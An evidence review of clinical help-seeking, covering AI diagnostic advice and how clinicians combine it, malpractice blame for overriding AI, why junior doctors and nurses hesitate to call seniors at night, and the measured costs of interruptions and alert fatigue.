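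Studies disagree about whether clinicians' experience affects how much they gain from advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a model's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. Everett and colleagues found that years of experience made no significant difference to scores.

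Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, also found no significant difference by experience in a trial of difficult kidney cases. Only 11 of the 97 participants were residents or interns, too few to rule out a difference. Participants with AI suggestions listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% without them. Before seeing the suggestions, the AI group had been right in only 25.4% of cases, well below the comparison group's 37.2%. They may have put less effort into a first answer that they knew they could revise, so before-and-after figures can exaggerate the benefit of advice.

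In that trial, participants corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which the AI's suggestion was right. Only 1 of 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. At those rates, free advice would be worthwhile for anyone wrong more than about 3% of the time, whereas the break-even error rate in the study of voice-box disease was about 30%. The 3% estimate depends heavily on the single answer that changed from right to wrong. If right answers became wrong 7.9% of the time, the upper end of the interval for that rate, the break-even error rate would be 14%. The scoring also made it hard for a right answer to become wrong, because participants could add the AI's wrong diagnosis to their list and still keep the right one.

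Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, suggest why seniors might use advice better than juniors. They tested software that predicts death in patients with kidney failure, and premature birth in multiple pregnancies. The 16 participants included doctors, nurses and students. In screen recordings from 12 of them, seniors inspected individual points on the risk chart more than three times as often as juniors did. This may help seniors notice when a prediction makes no sense.

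The study's accuracy figures are much weaker evidence. They cover eight people at one kidney department, each of whom assessed five patients with the software and five without it. With the software, accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among the five seniors (six more correct answers) and fell from 73% to 60% among the three juniors (two fewer). Neither change was statistically significant. The study defines a junior as someone with at most five years' experience, but its list of participants shows only one such person in that department.

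### Why AI help often fails to raise accuracy

In the kidney trial, the model alone listed the right diagnosis in 77.1% of cases, almost 20 points more than participants who had its suggestions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) investigated this kind of loss in an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they had contextual information about the patient that the AI lacked. On average, the contextual information improved their performance, but the predictions did not. Yet the AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists on a standard measure, according to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026).

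Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

Suppose 10% of similar patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and raises the estimate to 40%. The AI also gives 40%, based on the same shadow. If the two had used separate evidence, combining it would justify 80%. Because they used the same shadow, the right estimate is still 40%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire, since it would reduce the first mistake but worsen this double counting.

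Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Radiologists can still use their contextual knowledge on the cases they receive, and nobody has to combine two overlapping opinions. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has proposed a version in which AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's estimate only when they are unsure.

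Splitting cases calls for caution because it removes the human check on the AI's confident mistakes, and Peng and colleagues' theorem shows that confidence alone can be a poor guide to who is right. Sun and colleagues got their best results when some questions went to radiologists with AI guidance, although poor training of the alternative may explain part of that advantage.

Another possible remedy is to show a second opinion beside the AI's. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this with online workers who judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. When the workers always saw a second opinion, they followed wrong AI advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. Their accuracy did not change significantly. These results held whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or from another AI.

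The problem arises because when a less accurate second opinion disagrees with the AI, it usually casts doubt on good advice. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and the person in 70, and their errors are independent, they disagree in 38 cases, and the AI is right in 24 of those. Letting workers request the second opinion worked better for those who did so. They followed less wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, but only where the second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

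### Blame for overriding a correct warning

A doctor who overrides a correct AI warning may also face more blame than one who had no AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable when AI had detected the abnormality. Telling participants how often the AI made errors reduced this effect.

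Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's workflow matters, in *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). In both versions of their case, the AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal, the radiologist found no bleed, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. Each of the 282 participants read one version, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, 74.7% sided against the radiologist. When the radiologist had read it both before and after the warning, 52.9% did, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*.

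The comparable figure without AI was 56.3%, so reading twice appears to remove the extra blame. The 282 participants were split between only two versions, so the no-AI figure presumably comes from a different group and is a weaker comparison. AJMC (2026) adds that the experiment cannot predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality. Reading before seeing the warning also keeps the radiologist's first opinion independent, but it requires a second look.

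In England, judges rather than juries normally decide negligence claims. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that a doctor who declines to follow a statistically better AI is not automatically negligent, because the law asks whether the decision was reasonable. But courts expect a doctor who departs from an established protocol to explain why, and may find negligence if the doctor does not. If a hospital's protocol requires clinicians to respond to a prompt, recording why they dismissed it could protect them, but this takes time even when the prompt is a false alarm.

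## Interviews and surveys: why junior clinicians do or do not ask

In the experiments on advice, researchers supplied the second opinion, whereas a junior on a ward has to decide to ask for one. Interviews and surveys can establish the reasons juniors give, the unwritten rules they follow and the drawbacks they expect from calling. They cannot establish how often a missed call harms a patient, because that would require a count of every occasion when a junior could have called, with the patient's outcome each time. Juniors who were confidently wrong would not report a missed call, because they saw no need to make one.

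The surgeon Caprice Greenberg and colleagues reviewed 444 malpractice claims and found 60 cases in which a communication breakdown had harmed a patient, according to MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication*. A difference in status between the two people communicating contributed to 74% of the breakdowns. Because claims are a selected sample of cases that went badly, they cannot be used to calculate the rate of harm per missed call.

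### Protecting a reputation

Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009), in *Preserving Professional Credibility*, studied internal medicine and emergency teams at three urban teaching hospitals in Canada. They observed the teams for 216 hours and interviewed members briefly. They then held 36 longer interviews using videotaped scenarios, to bring out influences that people might not volunteer. The 124 participants were 31 attendings, 57 residents, 28 medical students and eight nurses. The researchers used grounded theory, which builds an explanation from field notes and transcripts instead of testing one set in advance.

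They found that trainees considered how important the clinical question was, whether it fell within their scope of practice, and whether the supervisor was available and approachable. Trainees were also influenced by their own skill, their wish for independence and the knowledge that seniors were evaluating them. Many of these factors are unrelated to the patient's condition.

Trainees believed that frequent or inappropriate requests would damage their credibility, so they built a case for the importance of a request, saved requests for a good moment, made a plan before asking and chose carefully whom to ask. Saving a question for the morning round delays the answer. Making a plan is good practice for becoming a senior, but hearing a finished plan first makes the senior's opinion less independent.

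A companion paper, *It's a Cultural Expectation* (2009), attributes the pressure to work alone to trainees' wish to belong to a profession of independent high achievers, heavy workloads and constant evaluation. It proposes that senior clinicians involve trainees when asking a colleague for help. The two papers report the same 216 hours of observation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

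*Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* (2018), a review, concludes that trainees are less likely to ask for help when a supervisor is intolerant, mentions being busy or complains about earlier calls, but that this may apply only when the need for help is not clear-cut. One example is a patient whose breathing rate rises from 18 to 24 breaths a minute. Sturman, Jorm and Parker (2020), in *With a grain of salt?*, held focus groups with Australian general practice trainees and found that the supervisor's credibility, among other things, influenced whether they asked.

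A trainee in general practice may also have to ask a supervisor for help in front of the patient. In *Configurations for obtaining in-consultation assistance from supervisors in general practice training*, 19% of trainees thought that asking lowered the patient's opinion of their competence, 25% thought that it raised the patient's opinion, and the rest saw no effect. Trainees who had worked at the practice for less than six months were more likely to expect asking to lower the patient's opinion of them.

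### Why nurses' reasons differ

A nurse has to decide to ring the junior doctor before the junior decides whether to ring a senior. Many hospitals guide the nurse's decision with an early warning system, which converts breathing rate, blood pressure and other measurements into a score and sets out whom to call at each level. Staff often don't follow it. O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues (2021), in *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, report that in one study of serious adverse events, staff had followed the protocol strictly in only 8% of instances.

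O'Neill and colleagues combined 18 qualitative studies from seven countries, with 599 participants, and grouped the barriers under five themes:

- **Governance:** protocols were unclear, training was patchy, wards were short of staff, and junior staff took the blame when seniors failed to act.
- **The rapid-response team's behaviour:** a rude reply, or none, discouraged the next call.
- **Professional boundaries:** some ward doctors resented nurses who called the team over their heads.
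- **Clinical experience:** some staff trusted their own judgement too much, and others doubted that they had recognised a deterioration.
- **The scoring system:** patients with chronic lung disease and similar conditions set off the system so often that staff ignored it.

Seven of the 18 papers reported fear of a reprimand or of looking stupid. Each paper counts once whether one participant mentioned fear or all of them did, so the count does not measure how often fear was the reason junior clinicians did not ask.

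Ten of the 18 studies included only nurses, so the findings describe junior doctors less well. Both groups fear looking foolish, but a junior doctor rings a senior who may evaluate them, while a nurse rings someone from another profession who may refuse to come. Flenady, Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a sociocultural framework of compliance*, interviewed 20 nurses and 10 doctors in Queensland. One nurse said doctors commonly responded with "why are you doing that, stop calling me", particularly at night. The same nurse complained that nurses had to answer in audits for paperwork that doctors had failed to complete. Another valued the score because it gave nurses the confidence to insist that a doctor come.

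The doctors had different complaints. One said that when a patient had a high score, everyone came to the bedside merely to change a number on the chart, which could waste their time. Doctors can raise the alarm threshold for a patient whose readings are always abnormal, but some hesitated, and seniors were not readily available to advise the juniors.

Observers notice things that people may not mention in interviews. For *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019) spent 55 hours observing 12 wards at two hospital sites in one English NHS trust. Staff often did not call again about a patient whose score stayed at the same abnormal level. If the breathless woman's rate stayed at 24 until morning, staff might start to see her as settled. The observers also affected what they saw. One nurse, on realising that they were interested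 in the scores, tapped a doctor on the shoulder to report a few abnormal readings.

Staff sometimes asked for help and did not get it. When one patient's oxygen level fell at 11 p.m., the nurse rang a junior doctor, who said to ring intensive care. Intensive care said to ring the ear, nose and throat team, which did not answer. Making staff more willing to ask would not have helped in that case. The study also cannot link missed calls to harm, because the observers saw no deterioration that staff had failed to detect.

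### Calling a senior at night

In *Page Me if You Need Me* (2012), Loo, Puri and colleagues gave the same overnight scenarios to 79 residents and 35 attendings in one American internal medicine programme. They asked the residents whether they would call an attending, and the attendings whether they would want to be called.

| What happens overnight | Residents who would call | Attendings who would want the call |
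|---|---|---|
| A lung collapses after a procedure and needs a chest tube | 31% | 85% |
| A family asks to rule out resuscitation for a patient in shock | 38% | 82% |
| That patient dies at 3 a.m. | 51% | 94% |
| The emergency department wants to send a patient to a general ward, but the resident suspects a heart problem | 67% | 97% |
| A patient has a heart attack and receives appropriate treatment | 49% | 60% |

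The difference in the last row could be due to chance. Wherever there was a clear difference, attendings wanted more calls than residents would make. Only 43% of attendings responded, and those most interested in supervision may have been more likely to respond. Nobody asked residents what they thought attendings wanted, so the gap does not prove that residents misjudged this, and some may have known but preferred not to call.

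The attendings accurately predicted how residents would respond to their parting words. Loo and colleagues listed nine things that attendings say when leaving for the evening, and asked both groups how likely residents would be to call after each, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Residents gave "page me if you need me" an average of 2.5, and attendings predicted 2.4. If the attending mentioned usually sleeping from ten until six, the averages were 1.6 and 1.4. The two groups were within 0.3 points of each other for all nine phrases. These attendings wanted to hear about a collapsed lung, but knew that their usual parting words would seldom lead to a call.

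The most direct figures on how residents and attendings misread each other concern teaching. *Shining a Light on Overnight Education* (Sani, Wistar and colleagues, 2018) surveyed residents and attending hospital doctors in San Francisco. Of the residents, 71% thought attendings were uninterested in teaching at night, but only 29% of attendings said they were. Similarly, 68% of attendings thought residents were uninterested, but only 33% of residents said they were. Fewer than 40% of each group replied, and people keen to teach or learn may have been more likely to do so. An attending who is willing to teach at night may also still be unwilling to be woken.

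In surveys that ask doctors why they hesitate to call for help, more cite the colleague's sleep than their own reputation. Thomas describes a study of 50 junior doctors by Rotella and colleagues, in which 36% worried about waking seniors and 12% said that fear of criticism or conflict had limited their calls. *Nighttime working as perceived by Italian anesthesiologists* (2023) surveyed 1,085 anaesthetists, of whom only 35% said without qualification that they felt comfortable calling in a colleague at night. Among the others, 52% said their main reason was that the colleague needed sleep before working the next day, 21% expected an argument about whether the case justified coming in, and 4% feared seeming unsuited to the job.

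These figures seem to contradict Kennedy and colleagues, but consideration for a tired colleague is easier to admit on a form than fear of looking weak. Kennedy's team designed its videotaped scenarios to draw out motives that people don't usually mention. Some of the Italian respondents were also qualified anaesthetists, who have less to fear from an evaluation than trainees do. Both motives probably play a part, but these studies cannot show how much each contributes.

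The supervisor's distance also matters. *Barriers to Accessing Nighttime Supervisors* (Catalanotti, O'Connor and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 20,744 internal medicine residents, 84% of those who took a national examination in 2017. In hospitals without a nocturnist, a senior doctor who works nights on site, 51.6% of residents reported at least one barrier to reaching a supervisor always or most of the time, compared with 28.2% in hospitals with one. Part of that gap comes from the survey's design, because one of the eight barriers was that the attending was not in the hospital. Where a nocturnist was present, the most common barrier was the resident's own wish to decide (15.7%), which having a senior doctor on site does not remove.

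### Lowering the cost of asking

When a rule lists the events that require a call, a resident can call without admitting doubt. *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009) recorded what happened before such a rule was in place. Residents did not tell the attending surgeon about 26 of 80 critical events, such as a move to intensive care. They said that every attending they contacted had been receptive, but they considered contact unnecessary for safe care in 61 of the 80 events. Discussion with the attending changed the patient's management in 18 of the 54 events they did discuss.

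The totals alone do not show that the residents misjudged when they needed help, because all 18 changes could have come from the 19 events for which they saw a need to call.

The four hospitals then adopted a list of events that required a call at any hour, and trained residents to use it. The list included cardiac arrest, unplanned transfusion, medication errors that needed treatment, a trainee's own concern and a nurse's request. Afterwards, residents failed to report 1 of 47 critical events (2%), compared with 33% before, according to MDedge. The number of patients whom attendings did not visit at weekends also fell by half, according to a US government agency's summary of the study, AHRQ PSNet's *A policy-based intervention for the reduction of communication breakdowns* (2017). The study had no comparison group, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a fall in unreported events.

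The drawback is that many calls change nothing. According to the agency's summary, about a third of calls altered management after the policy, the same share as before. For every 100 critical events, the rule therefore produced about 30 more calls, of which about 10 changed the plan and 20 did not. MDedge's *Improving Resident Communication*, a commentary, suggests that most calls merely passed on information. The extra calls could still be worthwhile if the changed plans were better ones, which the study did not establish. Early warning systems also require calls that staff do not make, so a written rule is not enough.

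A single senior can set a similar rule by wording their request differently. In the survey by Loo and colleagues, an attending's request to hear about every admission and every change of status raised residents' stated likelihood of calling to 4.5, and it was the only wording that did significantly better than "page me if you need me". However, the survey measured only what residents said they would do, and the junior still has to decide what counts as a change. The junior doctors in Rotella's study suggested a more specific measure, a handover that records the goals of treatment and a plan for foreseeable deterioration. For the woman with pneumonia, the plan could include the breathing rate at which to ring. This would take the day team a few minutes per patient, but so far the only support for it is the opinion of the people who would use it.

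A scheduled check-in spares the junior from having to justify a call. Physician's Weekly describes a surgical intensive care unit that required fellows (doctors in advanced specialist training) to phone residents at least once each night shift. Residents' communication of events improved by 10%. The unit also ran a seminar on acceptable ways to reach superiors, so the calls may account for only part of the improvement.

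A call can also come too early. At ten, the breathless woman was taking 18 breaths a minute, so there would have been nothing to report. An early call may also discourage a later one. When an attending took an update at ten and replied "Great job. We'll see you in the morning", residents rated their likelihood of calling again at 2.1, compared with 2.5 for "page me if you need me", although that difference may be due to chance. A senior who ends the ten o'clock call by asking for another at two would avoid the problem, but their sleep would be interrupted.

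Seniors can also help juniors who see no reason to ask by making the first move, as the fellows did by calling, or by visiting patients themselves. On the Harvard surgical services, attendings who visited patients at weekends changed the residents' management 46% of the time, compared with 33% when residents reported a critical event. The attendings may have chosen to visit the patients whose care most needed changing, so routine visits to everyone would probably change less. Visits also take seniors' time even when nothing is wrong, and they give juniors fewer chances to decide alone. However, in a study by Haber and colleagues that Thomas describes, residents rated their supervision more highly after an attending began working nights in the hospital, and reported no significant loss of autonomy.

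### Whether asking software avoids embarrassment

A junior doctor can consult software without waking anyone, but colleagues may think less of a doctor who uses it. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 276 clinicians each read one of three accounts of a physician. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 when the account involved no generative AI, 4.99 when the physician used it only to verify a decision, and 3.79 when the physician relied on it as the main decision-making tool. The participants still thought that AI could improve accuracy.

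Patients may also judge doctors who use AI, though less harshly. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a physician's competence at 3.85 with no mention of AI and 3.66 when the physician used it for diagnosis. Their willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to about 3.15 when the physician used AI for either diagnosis or treatment.

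Neither experiment included a physician who asked a senior colleague instead of using AI, so they cannot show which damages a physician's standing more. Participants in both also knew that the physician had used AI. A junior who consults software unobserved might avoid such judgement, but the senior would then not learn that the junior had been unsure.

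## Timed observation and alert records: what an interruption costs

When a junior rings, the senior is usually busy with another task or asleep. The call takes a few minutes. Afterwards the senior has to return to any earlier task, and may forget it or make a mistake in it. A pop-up warning also interrupts work, on a smaller scale, and clinicians who see too many warnings may stop reading them. Interruptions affect the person interrupted and that person's other patients, so the junior who rings or the committee that adds a warning seldom notices the effects. Researchers have measured some of these effects by following clinicians with handheld timers, and others from the logs that record every alert and the response to it.

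### Lost minutes and unfinished tasks

Johanna Westbrook and colleagues in Australia followed 40 doctors in a teaching hospital's emergency department for a total of 210 hours and timed each task. On average, each doctor had 6.6 interruptions an hour. The doctors did not return to 18.5% of the interrupted tasks while the observer was there. They may have finished some of these tasks later, since each session lasted only about an hour and a half, and others may no longer have needed doing.

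Longer tasks leave more time for interruptions, which makes it hard to measure how much an interruption slows a task. Health Imaging's *On-call and in-demand* reports that a scan that takes 5 minutes to read has a 37% chance of being interrupted, and one that takes 10 minutes has a 59% chance. Tasks with three or more interruptions took about seven minutes of working time, compared with a minute and a half for tasks with none. But when Westbrook's group allowed for the effect of task length, interrupted tasks took less time than expected. They suspect that doctors hurried or skipped steps to catch up, though they did not measure the quality of the work. If they are right, interruptions do some of their harm by lowering the quality of the work rather than by taking up time.

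An experiment avoids the problem because the researcher decides which tasks to interrupt. Drew, Williams and colleagues (*Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation*, 2018) gave 18 radiologists a list of scans and phoned them about three minutes into two of the four difficult ones. A recorded message asked them to find and interpret another patient's scan. The first call added 2.3 minutes to the interrupted scan (11.1 minutes compared with 8.8), not counting the time spent on the other patient's scan. Some of that time probably went to answering the phone and listening to the message. The second call added nothing, perhaps because the radiologists now expected it.

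Shorter interruptions also add up. *Perceived Nursing Interruptions During Medication Administration* cites 270 hours of observation in a Chinese hospital, where nurses giving drugs were interrupted 12.7 times an hour. The interruptions lasted about 28 seconds each and took up nearly 10% of the observed time.

### Errors in giving and prescribing drugs

In *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication* (2010), Westbrook and colleagues watched 98 nurses at two Sydney teaching hospitals prepare and give 4,271 doses to 720 patients. They compared these observations with the patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. Each interruption was associated with a 12.7% increase in clinical errors, regardless of the hospital or the nurse's characteristics. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four.

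The raw error rates do not rise by a steady 12.7% with each interruption. Nurses made at least one clinical error in 25.3% of uninterrupted doses and in 38.9% of doses with three interruptions. The totals imply a rate of about 23.5% for all the other interrupted doses, most of which presumably had one or two interruptions. A single interruption may therefore do little harm, and most of the harm may come when several occur during the same task.

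The group later studied emergency doctors, shadowing 36 of them for 120 hours during day shifts at a Sydney hospital. A pharmacist then checked 239 medication orders written by 28 of the doctors, without knowing which orders had been interrupted. The rate of clinical errors, such as choosing a drug unsuited to the patient's disease, was 2.8 times as high when doctors were interrupted (interval 1.23 to 6.49). Interruptions made no clear difference to procedural errors, such as leaving out a unit. This fits the idea that interruptions mainly disrupt the part of the task that needs thought, but the interval is wide because there were only 27 clinical errors.

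The same study found a larger effect from poor sleep, which is relevant to calls at night. Doctors who had slept less than usual made clinical errors at about 16 times the rate of those who had slept their normal amount. The interval runs from about 5 to 56, and doctors reported poor sleep in only 11 sessions, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, the juniors and anaesthetists who hesitated to wake a colleague because of the next day's work had a reasonable concern, since a senior's lost sleep may harm patients the next day more than the call burdens the senior at the time.

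Observation cannot establish that the interruptions caused the errors. Very sick patients need more complicated drugs, which are easier to get wrong, and they give colleagues more reasons to interrupt. Complicated doses also take longer to prepare, which leaves more time for interruptions, as a long scan does. Clinicians may also work differently when someone is watching. A systematic review published in October 2026, *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, still describes the link only as "a potential relationship".

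Experiments on interruptions give mixed results, which seem to depend on the task. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, a study in a simulated chemotherapy clinic, significantly more nurses made errors when interrupted than when left alone. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments in which interruptions had no detectable effect on doctors' diagnoses. This may be because doctors can reread a written case after an interruption, while nurses checking a syringe can lose their place in a sequence of steps.

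The quality of the answer the interrupter gets also matters. In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, emergency doctors had to stop listening to a medical student's report to check a heart tracing for signs of a heart attack. Switching tasks did not affect how accurately they read the tracing. This is mildly reassuring for a junior who worries that a distracted senior will give poor advice, but the study did not measure what happened to the student's patient.

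The most direct test of whether interruptions cause errors would be to reduce interruptions on some wards and count the errors. *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors* reports a trial that tried this by having nurses wear the vests. Interruptions affected 15% of doses in the vest group and 21% in the comparison group, but the difference could be due to chance, and there had been a larger gap before the trial began. Nurses made errors in about 7% of doses with the vests and 6% without. Because the vests did not clearly reduce interruptions, the trial could not show whether fewer interruptions would mean fewer errors.

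The way a message arrives may affect the risk of error. Becker's Hospital Review's *Calls interrupting pediatric ICU nurses can lead to medication errors, study finds* summarises an analysis of records for 257 nurses in a children's intensive care unit. Phone calls in the ten minutes before a nurse gave a drug were linked to errors, but text messages were not. A nurse can leave a text until the dose is finished. A junior with a question that can wait could therefore disrupt a senior less by sending a text, though this would be a bad way to report a deteriorating patient.

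### Calls to the radiology resident

*Do telephone call interruptions have an impact on radiology resident diagnostic accuracy?* (Balint, Steenburg and Lin, 2014) compared 13 months of telephone logs with a hospital's record of reading errors. *Hold the phone* (Yee, 2014) describes the setting, a children's radiology department where one resident worked from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. and could consult a senior radiologist. The resident wrote preliminary reports, which a senior checked in the morning. An error counted as major if the department had to tell the doctor who had ordered the scan about the change.

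The resident took an average of 4.2 calls in the hour before a major error, compared with 3.2 an hour on shifts without one. Each additional call in that hour raised the odds of a major error by 12%. The total number of calls per shift did not differ significantly between nights with and without major errors.

A busy night could produce both the calls and the errors. A radiologist quoted by Health Imaging explains that when the hospital is busy, "the scanners are busy" and so are the phones. The resident then has more scans to read and less time for each, and would make more errors even if nobody rang. A difficult case could also produce both, because a doctor worried about a child is more likely to ring about the scan, which may also be harder to read. According to Yee, 54% of the major errors arose between 7 p.m. and midnight, five hours of a 14-hour shift. If the phones also ring most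 in the evening, the hour before an error would contain more calls than the average hour even if the calls caused no errors.

Even if the calls did cause errors, the risk from each one would be small. The department recorded 51 major errors in 13 months, which means one occurred in about 0.9% of the hours worked. A 12% increase would add about 0.1 percentage points, or one more major error for roughly every 900 calls. At 44 calls a night, that would be one every three weeks. Many of those calls will have helped patients, and others could have gone to someone else. One of the researchers told Yee that many calls did not need a doctor, and that their hospital now has administrative staff answer the phone first.

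The experiment by Drew and colleagues was too small to settle whether calls cause reading errors. On the first pair of difficult scans, the radiologists were right in 44% of interrupted cases and 61% of uninterrupted ones. On the second pair, the figures were 47% and 41%. Neither difference was significant. After an interruption, the radiologists spent more time looking at their dictated notes and less at the images, perhaps to remind themselves what they had already checked. Only one of the eight who took a call while reading a scan with a broken breastbone noticed the fracture, compared with six of the ten who read it without interruption. The researchers picked out that scan after seeing the results, so this difference would need to be tested in another experiment.

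*The impact of interruptions on chest radiograph interpretation* may explain why average accuracy changes so little. In that experiment, interruptions made radiologists more inclined to call any X-ray normal, so they became less accurate on X-rays with subtle abnormalities (lower sensitivity) and more accurate on normal ones (higher specificity). These changes could offset each other in an overall accuracy figure.

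### How clinicians respond as alerts multiply

Most pop-ups take much less time than a telephone call. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite a large health system where 53,106 alerts a month appeared during hospital care and took about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or about five seconds each. Alerts that require more work take longer. In the cancer clinics studied for *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, staff spent an average of 53 seconds per visit completing an alert about smoking, and almost as long on visits where they postponed it.

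The larger worry is alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to alerts because they receive so many. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug warnings sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

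For each additional reminder per visit, the acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms, equivalent to a fall from 20% to 14%. If the additional reminders caused this fall, adding one can reduce the total number that clinicians act on. Three reminders per visit at 20% acceptance give 0.60 accepted reminders, while four at 14% give 0.56. The clinicians in the study received about three per visit, so they were already near the point where adding another would reduce the total accepted.

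Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, though, and did not test what happens when the same clinician starts to receive more alerts. Clinicians who receive many reminders tend to have patients with more problems than anyone can deal with in one visit. The researchers adjusted for the number of illnesses, but that number may not capture everything that makes a visit difficult.

Repetition also seems to matter. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same clinician and patient within a year, and acceptance was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in that share. Neither the number of patients a clinician saw nor the age of an alert had a clear effect. The researchers followed six new reminders over time, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination, which many patients have already had by late in the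 season. Cutting repeats therefore looks more promising than redesigning old alerts to look new.

Nurse practitioners, who have less training in pharmacology, were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept drug warnings, but they still accepted fewer than 1% of them.

### Why an override is not always a mistake

A clinician overrides an alert by dismissing it without doing what it recommends. Khan and Schnipper cite override rates of up to 96%, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, puts the highest rates for drug alerts above 90%. Rates can be lower for alerts aimed at a narrower group of patients. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients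 whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down.

That 37% combines two very different rates. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had a record of taking such painkillers before, but the published counts imply only 4% when there was no such record. Many presumably reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could take it again. This pattern does not suggest that clinicians were dismissing the warnings unread, though some of these overrides may have been wrong, because earlier tolerance does not rule out later harm.

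The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts support the same conclusion. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, published in 2025, covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 88% of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. If they did, the alert served its purpose by making them reconsider, even though the software counted the override as a failure. But some may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest, and the log doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

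Other alerts are wrong or badly timed. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* deals with warnings about drugs the patient has tolerated. A clinician told Khan and Schnipper about patients listed as allergic to a drug they had taken six times during their last hospital stay. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts doctors to verify a patient's medicines before the pharmacists have done their part. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

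Justified overrides can become a habit, and a clinician who overrides by habit would also dismiss the rare alert that matters. In the data from Ancker and colleagues, clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats. They may have reached a settled judgement about that patient, or they may have been overriding by habit.

Hospitals have reasons to keep adding alerts anyway. A member of one committee told Khan and Schnipper that the balance leans towards "over alerting is better than under alerting". Investigators can trace an error to a missing alert, but an error that a clinician makes after the fortieth pop-up of the day looks like an ordinary slip. An information systems specialist at the same hospital considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time.

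Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) describes a hospital that removed a warning about deteriorating patients because staff were noticing the deterioration before the alert appeared. The time staff spent on all its alerts fell from 143 to 65 hours a month. The hospital saw no evidence that staff were calling for help later than before, although a small delay in a few cases would be easy to miss.

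### A hypothetical shift

An invented example shows how an alert that helps one patient can harm another. A ward doctor receives 10 alerts an hour during a 10-hour shift. The doctor spends 5 seconds dealing with each alert and another 10 seconds getting back to the interrupted task. Each alert also raises the chance of an error in that task by 0.5 percentage points, and 2% of alerts change a decision for the better.

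Over the shift, 100 alerts take up 25 minutes, improve two decisions and cause half an error on average, or one every two shifts. One alert might lead the doctor to look again at the woman whose breathing rate has risen. Another might appear while the doctor is prescribing for the man in the next bed, who then gets the wrong dose. The alerts do more good than harm here if the errors are no worse than the ones they prevent, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions:

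| Change to the example | Decisions improved | Errors added | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 | 25 minutes |
| Only 0.5% of alerts help | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 minutes |
| Each alert adds 2.5 percentage points of risk | 2 | 2.5 | 25 minutes |
| The hospital removes 50 alerts that never help | 2 | 0.25 | 12.5 minutes |

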